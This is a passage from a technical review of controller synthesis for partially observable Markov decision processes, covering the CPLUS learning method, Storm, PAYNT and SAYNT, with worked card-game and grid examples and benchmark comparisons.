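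Suppose Storm rejects a controller and returns paths into bad states with a total probability of at least $1-\alpha$. A path's probability depends only on the actions taken along it, so if the planner's policy took the same actions on all of these paths, its risk would also be at least $1-\alpha$. But the planner's policy is safe with probability above $\alpha$, so it must take a different action from the controller on at least one path. CPLUS finds where they differ, adds a column, and gets at least one new node. If the machine behind the planner's answers has $n$ nodes, this can happen at most $n-1$ times.

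The proof also assumes that Storm always returns a finite set of paths, which can fail when the risk equals the limit exactly.

### Verified, failed or still running

A run of CPLUS can end with a verified controller or with "fail", or it can continue without end.

"Fail" means that the planner agrees with the rejected controller on every path of the counterexample, so CPLUS has nothing to correct. By the argument above, the planner's own policy then has a risk of at least $1-\alpha$. This is proven only for the planner with its current settings and stored answers, not for other policies. The earlier example with two doors fails because the planner confirms every step of the path down the corridor. After a failure, the user can try a different planner or a larger discount factor, with an empty cache so that the old answers aren't reused.

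The loop may never end if the planner's policy is not regular. For example, in the version of the duplicate-card game that forces a guess at a random time instead of setting a deadline, more draws never make the player's best guess worse, so her best policy is to wait until she has to guess and then name the card she has seen most often. After a long run of 1s followed by a long run of 2s, the best guess depends on which run was longer. A controller with a fixed number of nodes cannot distinguish all run lengths, so no finite controller reproduces this policy, and a learner required to match it exactly would add nodes forever.

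CPLUS may still succeed in such a game, because it stops as soon as a controller exceeds the threshold, and a controller that remembers only limited differences between the counts may do so. Success depends on the threshold and on the order in which CPLUS finds the disagreements, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Why nobody can test the planner first

Knowing in advance whether the planner's policy is regular would help, but no number of queries can determine this. A planner such as DESPOT is available only as a program that answers one history at a time, so any test covers only finitely many histories. The answers always fit some regular policy, since a controller can store them, and also some non-regular policy that gives the same answers but behaves in a more complicated way on longer histories.

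If a planner uses fresh random numbers, there is reason to expect that its policy is not regular. Suppose that at infinitely many histories two actions look almost equally good, so the choice depends on the sample, as in the earlier crash example. Storing the answers fixes each choice once CPLUS has requested it, but the choices at different histories are still independent draws. The probability that all these draws match a given controller is 0, and because there are only countably many finite controllers, the probability that the draws match any of them is also 0.

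The planner's randomness also affects runs that end. Two histories with the same belief should get the same action, but the planner may return different actions for them by chance. The table then has two rows where one would be enough, and the controller gets extra nodes that encode noise.

A deadline removes the difficulty in principle. If every run is decided within $H$ steps, only finitely many histories matter, and any policy restricted to them is regular. But the number of histories can grow exponentially with $H$. With ten observations that can appear at any time and a deadline of six steps, there can be a million sequences. By the theorem, the construction still terminates, but perhaps not within any useful time.

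### The controller is not the planner

A verified controller may behave differently from the planner it came from, because CPLUS stops as soon as a proposal passes verification. In the three-card game with a limit of six steps and a threshold of 0.5, the first proposal, which had seven nodes, passed. CPLUS had not queried the planner on most longer histories, so the controller's behaviour on them is generalised from shorter ones.

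The generalisation is worse than the planner's own choices if the planner would have distinguished situations that the table has not yet separated, but better if the planner makes occasional sampling errors deep in the tree that the controller doesn't copy. The safety probability that Storm computes applies only to the controller, so an operator who runs DESPOT itself in the field can't rely on it.

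CPLUS also doesn't maximise safety. A user who wants more than the threshold has to raise it and run the search again.

Chakraborty and colleagues say the controller has two main advantages over running the planner directly: it needs only one table lookup per step, and a failure to find a good policy is discovered before deployment.

### A precursor that decides by sampling

Zhang, Wu and Lin (2017), in *Supervisor Synthesis of POMDP based on Automata Learning*, had already combined L* with a sampling-based planner. Their work appeared in *Automatica* in 2021, with Wu as first author. They consider only goals with a fixed number of steps, such as "the probability of failure within three steps is at most 0.28", for which the problem is decidable.

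Their method learns a supervisor instead of a controller. A supervisor lists the actions, possibly several, that are permitted after each history. It is an automaton that reads observation-action pairs and accepts the permitted sequences. This makes the alphabet larger. The robot on the grid has three colours and four directions, so its supervisor would read twelve symbols, compared with three for the controller above.

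To answer a query about a single sequence of pairs, Zhang and colleagues fix its actions and compute the probability of failure along that sequence. The answer is "yes" if this probability is within the limit. Several sequences can each be within the limit but together exceed it, so the method may later have to change a "yes" to a "no", which never happens in ordinary L*.

Before the learning starts, they compute the safest policy and the riskiest one. If even the riskiest policy is within the limit, every action can be permitted, and if even the safest one exceeds it, there is no solution. Otherwise each proposed supervisor has to pass three tests:

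- It permits everything that the safest policy does.
- It never leaves the system without a permitted action.
- The probability of failure stays within the limit even if someone always picks the most dangerous permitted actions.

The last test is much harder than checking a finite controller, because a supervisor leaves choices open. Whoever makes those choices sees only observations, so finding the worst case is itself a planning problem with hidden state. For goals with a fixed horizon, this problem is EXPTIME-complete.

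Zhang and colleagues propose solving it with a modified POMCP. It plans to a fixed depth without discounting, which avoids the distortion that a discount factor causes. Its only reward comes at the end and equals the probability, under the exact belief, of having failed. But POMCP's result is an average over simulated runs, including runs that tried less dangerous actions, so it tends to underestimate the worst-case risk until the search has converged. The test may therefore accept a supervisor that exceeds the limit. Their soundness proof assumes that the test is exact. In CPLUS, sampling errors affect only the proposals.

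The paper works through one example with five states, three actions and two observations, designed to make the exact values easy to find. The safest policy has a risk of 0 and the riskiest 0.96. After two rounds of corrections, the third supervisor permits everything the safest policy does and never blocks, but its worst-case risk is 0.919. The method then removes the most probable failing sequence, which alone contributes 0.2916. This lowers the worst-case risk to 0.388, still above the limit of 0.28. Two further removals lower it to 0.271, and the supervisor passes in the sixth round.

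The final margin is only 0.009. A test that estimated a risk of 0.271 from 10,000 simulated runs of the worst policy would have a standard error of about 0.004, so its estimate could easily be off by half the margin or more. The worst policy would also have to be found first.

The method always terminates, because a fixed horizon allows only finitely many sequences. In the example there are 258 non-empty sequences, and the proof allows at most two rounds for each. The method is also complete, meaning that it finds a solution whenever one exists, even if that solution is a supervisor that permits only the safest policy. However, it may remove harmless sequences. When the risk comes from a set of paths, the method has to choose which one to forbid, and the most probable one may belong to a good policy.

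Chakraborty and colleagues know of no implementation of this method and no test beyond the hand-made example.

### A precursor that compresses a finished policy

*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) starts from a policy that Storm has already computed by exploring part of the belief MDP and finding the best action for each belief it reached. This policy is a long table that is hard to understand and takes up a lot of space. L* turns the table into a small controller.

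For an output query, the program looks up the belief that the observation sequence leads to and returns Storm's action. For an equivalence query, it takes one observation sequence for each belief in the table and compares the controller's action with Storm's. If the two differ, that sequence is the counterexample. Learning ends when the controller reproduces the whole table.

The equivalence query therefore compares the controller with Storm's policy and doesn't check a safety threshold. If that policy is unsafe, a controller that matches it is unsafe too. The method also needs the complete policy before it can start, whereas CPLUS calls its planner only for the histories that come up.

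Bork and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap in the table. "Don't care" marks sequences that cannot occur, as in CPLUS. "Don't know" marks sequences that can occur but lie beyond a cut-off, where Storm stopped exploring. They keep both as separate symbols during learning because two rows that look compatible may have to be separated later. They wait until the end to merge nodes using the "don't care" entries.

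The "don't know" entries must be replaced with real actions in one of three ways. The base version keeps the simple policies that Storm uses beyond a cut-off. One heuristic picks randomly among the actions that the controller takes elsewhere for the same observation, with probabilities that match how often it takes each one. The other treats "don't know" as "don't care", so the merging determines the action.

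The controllers have between 1 and 64 nodes, and more than 80% have fewer than ten. In one case, a policy with 4,517 belief states shrank to a controller with 12 nodes. Filling the gaps can improve or worsen the policy. For a robot crossing a four-by-four grid with a hole, Storm's policy succeeded with probability 0.8. Random choice among known actions raised this to 0.93 with six nodes, while merging lowered it to 0.71 with three. On a larger grid, where Storm's policy had an expected cost of 40.48, both heuristics produced controllers with an infinite expected cost.

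These mixed results show why controllers must be checked after learning. A controller that extends a policy beyond the cases its source covered may be much better or useless, and the table doesn't show which. Bork and colleagues therefore compute the value of each finished controller, and suggest running all the versions and keeping the best. They use these values only to choose between controllers, not to guide another round of learning.

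CPLUS can also query Storm's policy, because any program that returns an action for a given history can replace DESPOT. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this variant, in which Storm first computes a policy on part of the belief MDP. CPLUS looks up actions in that policy and queries DESPOT for beliefs that Storm never reached. Storm therefore both proposes actions and checks the finished controller. Learning can stop long before the controller reproduces Storm's policy, because the controller only has to exceed the threshold.

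## What model checkers can synthesise on their own

Storm and PRISM can also search for a controller without a simulator or a planner. Storm explores beliefs, while PAYNT, which uses Storm for its checks, searches sets of small controllers. These methods are alternatives to CPLUS, and Storm's policy can also replace DESPOT as CPLUS's action oracle.

### Exploring beliefs up to a cut-off

If only finitely many beliefs are reachable, a model checker can solve the belief MDP like any other MDP. Otherwise Storm builds a finite part of it, with a method that Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022) describe in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*:

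1. Start from the initial belief and add the successors of each belief under every action.
2. Stop when the number of beliefs passes a limit. In the experiments this was the number of POMDP states times the largest number of states that share an observation.
3. Give every unexplored belief at the edge, called a cut-off, the value that some fixed policy $\sigma$ would achieve from there.
4. Solve the resulting finite MDP.

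The cut-off values cost little. Storm computes once, for every POMDP state $s$, the value $U^\sigma(s)$ that the fixed policy achieves from $s$. The value at a cut-off $b$ is then the average

$$\underline V(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,U^\sigma(s).$$

In the experiments $\sigma$ had no memory, and Storm derived it from the solution of the underlying MDP.

The result is a sound lower bound on the best achievable value because a real policy achieves it. That policy follows the solution of the finite MDP until it reaches a cut-off and then switches to $\sigma$. This policy is a finite-state controller, with one node for each explored belief and extra nodes for $\sigma$ if $\sigma$ has memory. When the goal is to minimise a cost or risk, the same argument gives an upper bound.

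In the duplicate-card game with three cards, a player can bring her chance of winning as close to 1 as she likes by drawing enough times. Suppose the value at a cut-off is the best value among three fixed policies, each of which always names one particular card. Cutting off after one draw gives a lower bound of 0.5, after three draws 0.5625 and after five 0.617. A player who draws five times and names the card she has seen most often does win with probability 0.617. But the bound rises slowly, and the calculation does not show that the true limit is 1.

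On most of their benchmarks, Bork and colleagues found that the lower bound was within 10% of a separately computed upper bound. For Drone 4-2, a model with 1,226 states, Storm took less than a second to show that some controller succeeds with probability 0.86. The upper bound was 0.97.

### Staying safe forever

When the goal is to reach a target, a run ends once it gets there, so deeper exploration often leaves fewer runs undecided at the cut-offs. A run that has to stay safe forever never ends. If it keeps reaching new beliefs, it will hit a cut-off however deep Storm explores, and whether it stays safe after that depends on the fixed policy.

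Suppose a machine has a lever that the controller must push alternately left and right, starting with left. Pushing the wrong way breaks the machine. With probability 1/2, the machine also has the hidden fault from the first section, which makes it crash with probability 1/2 at each step. As long as the machine works, the controller sees the same signal. Alternating keeps the machine safe forever with probability 1/2, and no policy can do better.

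Each safe step makes a fault less likely and so produces a new belief, which means Storm has to cut off its exploration somewhere. A fixed memoryless policy receives only the one signal, so it can only push left every time, push right every time, or choose at random with fixed odds. All of these eventually break the machine with probability 1, so every cut-off has the value 0. Every surviving run reaches a cut-off, so the bound at the start is also 0 however many steps Storm explores, and this shows only that the risk is at most 1.

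The policy Storm extracts is no better as an action oracle. Every action in the explored part has value 0, so a push in the wrong direction ties with a push in the right one. DESPOT would do better here, because discounting favours later failures over earlier ones, so it would keep alternating.

Bork and colleagues have another technique, clipping, that repairs this example. Clipping replaces a belief $b$ with a simpler belief $\tilde b$ by discarding some probability, and it assumes the worst for the discarded part. If $\delta(s)$ is the amount removed from state $s$ and $\Delta$ is the total, then

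$$V^*(b)\ \ge\ (1-\Delta)\,V^*(\tilde b)+\sum_s\delta(s)\,L(s),$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $L(s)$ is the worst value that any policy could produce from $s$, even one that sees the state. The inequality holds because a controller may always act as if the discarded states were impossible.

For the lever machine, Storm can discard the faulty half of the initial belief and count it as a crash. The remaining belief is that the machine has no fault. Only two beliefs are reachable from it, one for each direction the lever needs next. Storm can solve the loop between them without a cut-off, which gives a bound of 1/2, the exact value.

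Clipping takes a lot of computation because Storm solves a small optimisation problem for each belief it clips. On Rocks 12, a model with 6,553 states, clipping to a fine enough grid lowered the expected cost from 38 to 20, which a matching lower bound proves optimal. On Drone 4-1, a coarse grid brought no improvement and finer ones hit the two-hour time limit. Bork and colleagues conclude that clipping generally does no better than plain cut-offs. It also helps little when costs are unbounded, since the worst outcome may then be infinite.

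### Proving that no controller is good enough

A lower bound can show that a good controller exists, but neither a lower bound nor a failed run of CPLUS can show that none does. Proving that no policy can reach a threshold requires an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. Such bounds are the subject of *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020).

The easiest such bound to compute treats the state as visible from the cut-offs on, as DESPOT's upper bound can, so the value at a cut-off is at most the average of the underlying MDP's values. For the lever machine this immediately gives 1/2, since a faulty machine cannot be saved even when the state is known. Together with the bound from clipping, this answers the question. For the card games it gives only the trivial bound of 1.

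A tighter bound uses a grid of beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the resolution. After one safe step, the lever machine has a fault with probability 1/3. On a grid with $\eta=2$, this belief lies between 0 and 1/2 and is their average with weights 1/3 and 2/3. Storm therefore replaces it with a random jump to 0 or 1/2, using those weights as probabilities. This is as if the controller were told which of the two beliefs was right. Extra information can't make the best policy worse, so the value of the resulting finite MDP is a sound upper bound.

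PRISM's method for POMDPs, which Norman, Parker and Zou published in 2017, uses a fixed grid of this kind, based on a 1991 construction by Lovejoy. It returns an interval that contains the optimal value. Solving the grid MDP gives the upper end, and evaluating that MDP's optimal policy on the real problem gives the lower end. The lower end can be very loose, because the policy relies on information it won't have in the real problem. On one grid problem with 17 states, PRISM returned the interval from 0.21 to 1.0 at resolution 4. Storm narrowed it to between 0.93 and 0.94, which shows that a threshold of 0.9 is achievable and 0.95 is not.

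PRISM could not just refine its grid, because the number of beliefs grows too quickly. If $n$ states share an observation, a grid of resolution $\eta$ contains $\binom{\eta+n-1}{n-1}$ beliefs for that observation, which is 293,930 for ten states at resolution 12. At that resolution, PRISM used up its 32 GB of memory on nearly all the problems with infinitely many beliefs. Storm builds only the grid beliefs it reaches and refines the grid for observations where the fit is worst.

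PRISM is sometimes more accurate than Storm. For a network benchmark with about 20,000 states, Bork and colleagues report that PRISM found the maximum expected reward, 557, in 39 minutes. Storm's cut-offs reached 537 in 2.3 seconds.

A grid can also hurt when the problem would be easy without one. Crypt 6 has about 70,000 states but only finitely many reachable beliefs, and Storm computed the exact probability, 0.2, in under nine seconds. With the refinement loop on a grid, the upper bound was still 0.94 at the half-hour time limit.

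### Searching sets of small controllers

PAYNT searches for finite-state controllers without using beliefs. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) describes a search with two stages. The outer stage fixes a set of candidate controllers, for example all those with $k$ nodes, and the inner stage looks for a good one in that set. If there isn't one, the outer stage allows more memory.

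Checking candidates one by one would take too long, so the inner stage checks whole sets at a time. It builds an MDP that may follow a different candidate at every step, and which can therefore pick different actions in two states that look the same to a controller. The MDP's best value is thus an upper bound for every controller in the set. If this bound is below the threshold, PAYNT discards the set. If the MDP's worst value meets the threshold, every candidate is a solution. Otherwise PAYNT splits the set and checks each part.

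The missing-card game shows how much this saves. A one-node controller must give one fixed response to each card, and there are four responses, which makes $4^3=64$ controllers if the first action is always a draw. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. For the full set the bound is 1, since a cheating player knows which card is missing. Splitting by the response to card 1 gives four sets of 16:

| Response to card 1 | Upper bound | Result |
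|---|---|---|
| name card 1 | 2/3 | discard |
| name card 2 | 5/6 | discard |
| name card 3 | 5/6 | discard |
| draw again | 1 | split further |

If the player names card 2 whenever she sees card 1, she loses when card 3 is missing and her first draw is card 1. This happens with probability 1/6, and her responses to the other cards cannot prevent it. Splitting the last set by the response to card 2 gives bounds of 2/3, 1/2, 5/6 and 2/3, so PAYNT can discard everything that is left. Nine checks have ruled out all 64 controllers, and the outer stage can move on to controllers with two nodes.

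PAYNT can also use one rejected candidate to rule out others. *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes how it looks for a small part of the rejected Markov chain that violates the threshold on its own. Every other candidate that makes the same choices in that part must also fail. In the card game, the losing path above has probability 1/6, above the allowed 0.1, and depends only on the response to card 1, so rejecting one controller for this path removes 16. CPLUS uses its counterexamples differently and never excludes a set of controllers.

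The 2025 framework covers more than POMDPs because it works on coloured MDPs, in which colours mark choices that have to agree, such as the actions in two states with the same observation. The same search can therefore fill in the missing parts of a program. In a power-management example with over 43 million candidate programs, one check of a program with a queue of length 1 showed that the queue lost too many requests whatever the other settings, so PAYNT could drop all programs with that queue length.

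This approach scales poorly with controller memory. With the first draw fixed, the missing-card game has 64 tables with one node, 262,144 with two, about 5.2 billion with three and $2.8\times10^{14}$ with four. The winning controller in the first section has four nodes, though three are enough if the controller ignores card 1 until it has seen another card. Checking sets of tables delays this growth but doesn't prevent it. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) describes a small problem whose best controller needs three nodes. The search covered about 20 billion candidates with 545 checks. PAYNT found the best controller after 105 checks and spent the other 440 proving that no three-node controller is better. The problem is trivial for Storm's belief exploration, since only nine beliefs are reachable.

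A finished search proves that a controller is the best of those with the same number of nodes, which CPLUS can't do. The proof doesn't cover larger controllers.

*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* uses Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, for the splitting. The solver fixes one choice at a time, and Storm computes the best value that any completion could reach. If that value is too low, the solver records the conflict and tries another combination. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, it would drop the choice "name card 2 on seeing card 1", because the best value would then be 5/6. The method, SMPMC, therefore rejects incomplete controllers and doesn't need the computationally demanding step of generalising from a complete one.

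A logic solver also makes it easy to restrict the shape of the controller, for example to a small decision tree, and SMPMC can prove that no tree of a given size is good enough. On a few hundred benchmarks, SMPMC was generally at least competitive with specialised tools and solved many problems they could not. For a POMDP, someone still has to choose the amount of memory in advance.

These searches cover only deterministic controllers. Junges and colleagues show that finding a controller that may randomise is equivalent to choosing unknown transition probabilities in a Markov chain, so tools for that problem apply.

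### SAYNT: each search feeds the other

Storm does badly when its cut-off policy is poor, and PAYNT does badly when it has too many candidate controllers. *Search and Explore* combines them in a tool called SAYNT, which passes each one's results to the other.

From PAYNT, Storm gets a better policy for its cut-offs. Let $p_{s,n}$ be the probability that PAYNT's controller succeeds from state $s$ and node $n$. The cut-off value becomes

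$$\underline V(b)=\max_n\sum_s b(s)\,p_{s,n},$$

which means that a run arriving at the cut-off switches to PAYNT's controller in its most suitable node. For the lever machine, PAYNT only has to search 16 two-node tables to find the one that alternates. With that controller at the cut-offs, Storm's bound rises from 0 to the exact value of 1/2 without any clipping.

PAYNT's controller can improve Storm's result even if it isn't good itself. On Drone 8-2, which has 13,000 states, PAYNT took 28 seconds to find a controller that succeeds with probability 0.90. Storm alone reached 0.60 after 3 seconds and 0.68 after 101 seconds. With PAYNT's controller at the cut-offs, Storm reached 0.96 in 3 seconds.

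In turn, PAYNT uses Storm's policy to narrow its search. It first considers only the actions that Storm's policy takes for each observation. If the policy takes three different actions for the same observation, the controller needs at least three nodes to copy it, so PAYNT allows that much memory for that observation. Because this restriction may exclude the best controller, PAYNT searches the full set afterwards. On the problem with 20 billion candidates, this approach cut the number of checks by a factor of ten, and PAYNT found the best controller after 23 checks.

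SAYNT alternates between 60 seconds of PAYNT and 10 seconds of Storm until time runs out. After each round the user has two controllers to choose from, usually a larger, belief-based one from Storm and a smaller one from PAYNT.

The developers designed one test, Lanes+, to be hard for each tool on its own. A driver has to cross three lanes, each with eight positions that look the same, and the right action depends on the position. This puzzle repeats 100 times, followed by larger versions of two small problems, one hard for Storm and one for PAYNT. An optimal controller for the lanes needs eight nodes, and about $10^{43}$ controllers have that much memory. The goal is to minimise the expected time. Within 15 minutes, Storm found a controller with an expected time of 18,870 and PAYNT found one with 8,223. Storm with PAYNT's controller at its cut-offs reached 6,471. The full loop reached 4,805,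 which equals the known lower bound, so no policy can do better.

Results on the other benchmarks are more modest. *Search and Explore* gives these values for a time limit of 15 minutes, together with a bound that no policy can beat:

| Problem | Goal | PAYNT | Storm | SAYNT, from beliefs | SAYNT, from PAYNT's search | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+ | low | 8,223 | 18,870 | 4,805 | 6,591 | 4,805 |
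| Refuel-20 | high | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Network 3-8-20 | low | 11.04 | 10.27 | 10 | 11.04 | 4.31 |
| Hallway | low | 15.54 | 12.55 | 12.55 | 15.46 | 11.5 |
| Tiger | high | 7.93 | 50.38 | 50.38 | 31.61 | 159 |

On Hallway and Tiger, the loop does no better than Storm alone. On Refuel-20, it improves on Storm by more than half but remains far from the bound. None of these tools can find a controller for Refuel-20 with a success probability above 0.5 or prove that none exists.

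The loop's default settings don't always help either. On the Query-s3 problem, where higher is better, PAYNT alone reached 502 and the loop only 482. Giving PAYNT 90 seconds per round instead of 60 raised the loop's result to 511. On Rocks 12, Storm with clipping found the optimal controller in 15 seconds, while the loop took 235 seconds to match it.

The smaller controllers are often nearly as good. For Query-s3 with the longer rounds, the larger controller has about 7,700 table entries and achieves a value of 511.3, while the smaller one has 26 entries and achieves 509.5. SAYNT also uses a quarter to a third of the memory that Storm uses alone, which matters because Storm quickly filled the test machine's 64 GB.

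### Goals that need endless runs

A patrol robot may have to keep returning to its charging station forever, which is neither a safety nor a reachability goal. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such requirements, and a standard construction turns an LTL formula into an automaton that runs alongside the POMDP and tracks progress.

Earlier work steered planners towards LTL goals by rewarding them for reaching states from which a fully informed controller could succeed. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, show that this reward can mislead the planner. In their example, two states look the same, but one requires the action $c$ and in the other $c$ leads to a dead end. Both states earn the full reward because a controller that sees the state succeeds with probability 1, but no policy succeeds with certainty if the controller can't tell them apart. The reward therefore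 makes two actions look equally good at the start, although only one is optimal.

Their remedy relies on the one property that an algorithm can decide here, success with probability 1, which depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. The method computes sets of states for which a single policy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in the set. It then gives a belief a reward equal to the probability that the belief assigns to such a set. This reward is a certified lower bound on the chance of success from that belief, because the controller can follow the set's policy even if that policy fails from every state outside the set. For the lever machine, "no fault" is such a set, and the initial belief gets a reward of 1/2. The argument is the same as for clipping, but it needs no grid or optimisation problem.

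The weakness of this method is that it certifies a set only if success is certain. If every route to the charging station carries an unavoidable 1% risk of failure, it can't certify any belief before that risk and has to find the certified beliefs beyond it. Zhou and colleagues use POMCP for this search, so their method still relies on sampling. Once the robot reaches a belief that lies entirely inside a certified set, it can switch to the verified policy and will succeed with probability 1. They estimate the chance of reaching such a belief by averaging over POMCP's simulated runs.

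## Measured results against Storm and PAYNT

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with Storm's belief exploration and with PAYNT on random grids, hallways, card games and a few navigation problems. They ran two variants of CPLUS. One used DESPOT as its action oracle, with the default discount factor of 0.95, and the other used a policy that Storm computed in advance.

Every tool had a limit of 600 seconds per problem on a 20-core server with 251 GB of memory. Storm on its own spent 60 seconds exploring beliefs and then solved the resulting MDP.

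The reported times for PAYNT and CPLUS measure how long each took to find the first controller that beats the threshold. Storm's time covers its whole run, because it searches for the highest value it can certify and has no threshold to stop at. A shorter exploration might have been enough in some cases, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Storm.

### Random grids

In the grid problem, a robot has to avoid holes forever on a square board where a random tenth of the cells are holes. Moves succeed with probability 0.9, as on the coloured grid. The robot starts in a random safe cell, and since all safe cells look alike, it learns only that it hasn't fallen yet. The study used five random boards of each size. These are the numbers solved at a threshold of 0.5:

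| Side of the board | CPLUS with DESPOT | PAYNT | Storm alone | Estimated safety of always moving one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.44 |

PAYNT took at most about 0.01 seconds, and its controllers have a single node. Such a controller must always push the robot in the same direction, so the robot can survive only if the walls stop it without harming it. It then walks to a wall and stays there, which works if no hole is in its path.

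The last column estimates how often that happens. If the start is equally likely to be any safe cell and each other cell is a hole with probability 0.1, the average probability over a board of side $N$ is $(1-0.9^N)/(0.1N)$. The best of the four directions is usually somewhat better than average, which fits with PAYNT still solving four boards of side 20.

Storm explored between 3 and 18 million beliefs per board on average and reported a value of 0 for every board. As on the lever machine, the cause was a poor fixed policy at the cut-offs. An agent following a fixed policy that mixes directions wanders until it falls into a hole, which would explain a value of exactly 0.

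PAYNT's one-node controllers would have repaired this if Storm had used them at the cut-offs, as SAYNT does, but the study didn't include SAYNT.

CPLUS failed on at least eleven boards that PAYNT's controllers prove to be solvable. Chakraborty and colleagues don't say whether those runs ended in "fail" or hit the time limit. Whenever CPLUS did solve a board, its first proposal passed, so counterexamples never helped on this problem. The robot sees almost nothing, so the number of observations can't be the obstacle.

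The discount factor is a plausible cause. Suppose the robot alternates between left and right in a row with a hole five cells away on each side. It drifts only when a move fails, so it takes more than 200 steps on average to fall. It is certain to fall eventually, but at $\lambda=0.95$ this policy scores about 0.98. Always walking left would score far worse in that row, although it is the better policy on many boards. If the planner favored staying near its starting point, CPLUS would produce controllers that Storm rejects, and the planner would then confirm the same actions along the failing paths. Larger boards have fewer rows without holes, so the problem would grow with size. The study did not try other discount factors, so this is a guess.

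At the lower threshold of 0.2, CPLUS solved all twenty boards, in about five to seven seconds each.

### A hallway that requires counting

The hallway-simple-50 model has 154 states and four observations. The robot has to go right 50 times and then down. Since it can't see how far it has come, a deterministic controller has to count its steps.

CPLUS found a 53-node controller on its second proposal, in 139 seconds with DESPOT and 23 seconds with Storm's policy. PAYNT reached the time limit. If the robot has four possible moves, there are $212^{212}$, or about $10^{493}$, tables with 53 nodes, and PAYNT would have to search all the smaller sizes first. It also has no size at which it can stop searching, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the smallest sufficient memory is undecidable. The learning table needs only 213 rows for the same controller, one for the start and one for each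 pair of node and observation.

Storm alone took about a second, and its policy reaches the target with probability 1, but that policy is randomised. If wrong moves do no damage, a robot that keeps choosing at random can eventually reach the end of the hallway without counting anything.

CPLUS had a harder problem to solve than PAYNT and Storm, which had no deadline to meet. CPLUS needs a deadline to turn a target into a safety goal, and its controller reaches the target within 100 steps with probability above 0.99. A randomised policy may well miss this deadline, because a robot that goes right on half of its moves needs 100 steps on average to go right 50 times.

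The discount factor did no harm here, since every failure comes at the deadline and so has the same weight.

Without a deadline, a controller with a few nodes is enough for the smallest hallway, which has 16 states. PAYNT found one with five nodes in 1.4 seconds, while CPLUS took 78 seconds to find one with 25 nodes.

### Card games and navigation

The card games are the missing-card games ("removed" in the table) and the duplicate-card games ("added"). Each has either a deadline of twice the number of cards or a 0.05 probability of a forced guess at each step. The table lists some informative rows, including the hallway. It gives the time for every method, along with the controller's size for the two CPLUS variants and PAYNT, and the certified value for Storm.

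| Problem and threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm's policy | PAYNT | Storm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallway-simple-50, 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | 53 nodes, 23 s | none | 1.00, 1 s |
| 5 cards, one removed, deadline, 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | 47 nodes, 16 s | none | 0.85, 8 s |
| 4 cards, one added, deadline, 0.5 | 356 nodes, 225 s | 108 nodes, 184 s | none | 0.56, 0.01 s |
| 5 cards, one added, deadline, 0.5 | none | none | none | 0.51, 93 s |
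| 5 cards, one removed, forced guess, 0.5 | 337 nodes, 545 s | 31 nodes, 8 s | none | 0.64, 0.01 s |
| 3 cards, one added, forced guess, 0.5 | 12 nodes, 9 s | 15 nodes, 12 s | none | 0.64, 183 s |
| 8 cards, one added, forced guess, 0.2 | 68 nodes, 149 s | 68 nodes, 141 s | none | 0.25, 152 s |
| Cheese maze, random moves, 0.8 | 14 nodes, 8 s | 12 nodes, 3 s | 1 node, 0.01 s | 0.99, 232 s |
| Collecting rocks, 0.5 | 12 nodes, 33 s | 26 nodes, 16 s | 1 node, 0.05 s | 1.00, 7 s |

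PAYNT is fastest by a wide margin on problems where a controller needs only one or two nodes, such as the maze and the rock problem. It fails in most card games with more cards, because a good player has to remember what she has seen. The added games need the most memory because the player has to compare counts. With four cards, there are 330 ways to distribute up to seven draws, so a controller that keeps all the counts has hundreds of nodes.

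A large number of observations can also hurt PAYNT, even when the task needs no memory. In the game with eight cards and one added, a player who names the first card she draws wins with probability of about 2/9, or 0.22, which beats the threshold of 0.2. PAYNT found a one-node controller for the seven-card version in 0.01 seconds but none for eight cards in ten minutes. With eight cards and nine possible actions, there are 43 million ways to react to the cards, even without memory.

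The row with 545 seconds shows the effect of the planner's randomness. In this game, a player only needs to remember which cards she has seen, up to three, and to guess once she has seen a fourth. That takes 26 nodes. The controller learned from Storm's policy has 31, and the one learned from DESPOT has 337. DESPOT can choose different actions for the same belief, which adds nodes, while Storm's policy always chooses the same one. Querying DESPOT also takes longer than looking up an action in Storm's policy, so the extra nodes add a lot of time.

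Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the slowdown of CPLUS on the larger problems to the number of observations, which lengthens the learning table. The card games don't isolate this effect, because their memory needs grow at the same time. Between four and five cards in the removed game with a deadline, the number of observations rises only from 12 to 14, but the controller grows from 48 nodes to 118. The maze and the rock problem allow a better comparison because their controllers are similar in size, with 14 and 12 nodes, while the maze has 8 observations and the rock problem has 66. The maze needs a table of at least 113 rows and takes 8 seconds, and the rock problem needs at least 793 rows and takes 33 seconds. However, the rock problem also has far more states, which may account for some of the extra time.

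The card games also show that Storm can handle some infinite belief spaces. In the added games with a forced guess, infinitely many beliefs are reachable, but Storm still certified useful values after exploring up to 10.8 million of them. Only 0.6% of runs in these games are still undecided after 100 steps, so the cut-offs hardly matter. Storm fails completely only on the grids, where infinitely many beliefs are reachable and the runs never end.

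### Does the combination solve anything new?

Storm or PAYNT can solve every problem in the study that CPLUS solves with DESPOT as its oracle, so adding it would not let a user who already has both tools solve more of these problems.

Apart from the grids, the full results cover 47 combinations of model and threshold. CPLUS with DESPOT solved 35 of them. It beat PAYNT on nine:

- two hallways, including the one with 50 steps;
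- the five-card removed game and the four-card added game with a deadline;
- at threshold 0.5, the removed games with four and five cards and the added game with three cards, all with a forced guess;
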